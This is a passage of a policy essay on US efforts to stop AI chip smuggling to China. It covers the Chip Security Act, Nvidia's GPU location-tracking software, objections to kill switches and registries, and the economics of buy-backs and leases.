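In early December 2026, the bill was close to passing but was not yet law. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first publicly backed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last needed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Jim Banks was still urging the Senate to pass the export measures in remarks his office released on 6 December, according to IANS's *Republican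 Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing. Its later actions support Foster's account, at least for newer chips.

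On 30 November Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States must use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Nvidia had earlier presented its tracking software as a way for large cloud companies to manage their GPUs (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*). The software uses server data and communication delays to estimate whether GPUs are at authorized sites, and it covers more than 100,000 GPUs (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). That is about 0.5 percent of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in Epoch AI's count, though the new requirement should increase the share.

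Nvidia will also check sites in person, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* that a new compliance chief will report to the board and to Jensen Huang, who has returned as chief executive.

Rajaraman and colleagues note that operators can disable or remove monitoring software of this kind. A neocloud that wants more chips from Nvidia has a good reason to keep it running. Nvidia has already used that kind of pressure in Southeast Asia, where cloud companies must join its monitoring program to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. A second-hand buyer may want nothing from Nvidia and can choose not to install the software.

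The software could still help trace resold GPUs through the seller. If a neocloud's count drops from 1,000 GPUs to 900, Nvidia can ask what happened to the other 100 and might get a dealer's name, which is more than it usually learns now. Avellar and Grunewald say the location check will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips, and it is unclear whether it will cover A100s.

### Objections to tracking

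Nvidia's best-known objection is about security. In August 2025, it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025).

This is a good argument against remote shutdown but a much weaker one against a location check, since a chip can sign a random number without giving anyone the power to turn it off. The signing software could still contain flaws, so outside experts should be able to examine it. Some proposals go further than a location check. Hendrycks and colleagues would let a chip disable itself after crossing a forbidden border, and Rajaraman and colleagues designed a system that stops a chip whose location permit has expired. A fault in either mechanism could shut down a lawful owner's data center.

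Chinese officials have warned Nvidia about tracking features and possible back doors. Chinese companies can't legally buy the most restricted chips, so the warning mainly affects licensed sales, but buyers in other countries may have similar worries. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote shutdown is political, because many governments won't accept a system that gives one country control over their computers. Inspections and location checks give the US government less power than remote shutdown does, but a foreign company may still dislike answering to it for a GPU bought from a neighbor.

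Response times reveal only a chip's approximate location and nothing about the work it does. Monitoring software can collect much more, including how busy each GPU is, which could be useful to a competitor. A registry would also help thieves find GPUs to steal, since an H100 is small and worth about as much as a car. The government could keep addresses separate from owners' names and limit who may search them, although any large database can leak.

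Paperwork would burden lawful buyers more on small sales than on large ones. If each resale required $200 of paperwork, that would add 0.4 percent to the cost of a $50,000 server but 8 percent to the cost of a single $2,500 A100. Exempting small sales would spare hobbyists and laboratories, but smugglers might then buy 64 A100s in 16 batches of four, so officials would need a way to add up purchases by related buyers.

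Tracing would probably lower resale prices by adding paperwork and reducing the number of eligible buyers. Some of the lost demand may come from people who plan to divert the GPUs, and excluding them is part of the purpose. Honest sellers might recover some of the lost value, because a documented history helps buyers avoid stolen or altered hardware. Used-car buyers pay for such histories, but it is hard to know whether GPU buyers would pay enough to cover the cost.

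### Buy-backs and leases

Nvidia or the government could instead buy old GPUs before they reach dealers. This would work for A100s and H100s already in use, and nobody would have to track the GPUs after they were bought. However, the buyer would have to outbid smugglers.

Take the June 2026 price of about $90,000 for eight A100s in China. After tax and the broker's fee, a smuggler receives $75,000. If customs officers seize one server in five and freight costs $3,000, the most a smuggler can pay without expecting a loss is

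0.8 × $75,000 − $3,000 = $57,000

A buy-back price of $60,000 would beat that offer. At that price, the 9,600 A100s that Core 4 listed on eBay would cost $72 million, if their owner agreed to sell. But a B300 server sells for $3 million in China, so by the same calculation a smuggler could pay up to about $2.1 million for one, almost four times the American price of a new one. Nobody could afford a buy-back at that price, because people would buy new servers just to sell them back.

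Even for A100s, a buy-back would take GPUs away from universities and small companies as well as smugglers. The organizer could resell them to approved buyers at a loss. An owner who has already diverted a GPU would have nothing to return.

Leased GPUs would still belong to a company that wants them back. A lease can require annual counts, forbid moving the hardware without permission and let the leasing company inspect it. A customer who sent leased GPUs to Hong Kong would have broken a contract and disposed of someone else's property. The owner could sue in a Hong Kong court, even though Hong Kong doesn't enforce US export controls.

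The cost would fall mainly on whoever financed the leases. Nvidia now receives the full price when it sells a GPU. If it leased GPUs instead, it would wait years for the same money and bear the loss if rents fell. Specialist leasing firms could take on part of that risk, as they already do for some data centers.

A front company could still take a lease, make a few payments and disappear with the hardware. Leasing also doesn't cover the A100s and H100s that customers have already bought. And when a lease ends, the leasing company must rent the old GPU again, destroy it or sell it.
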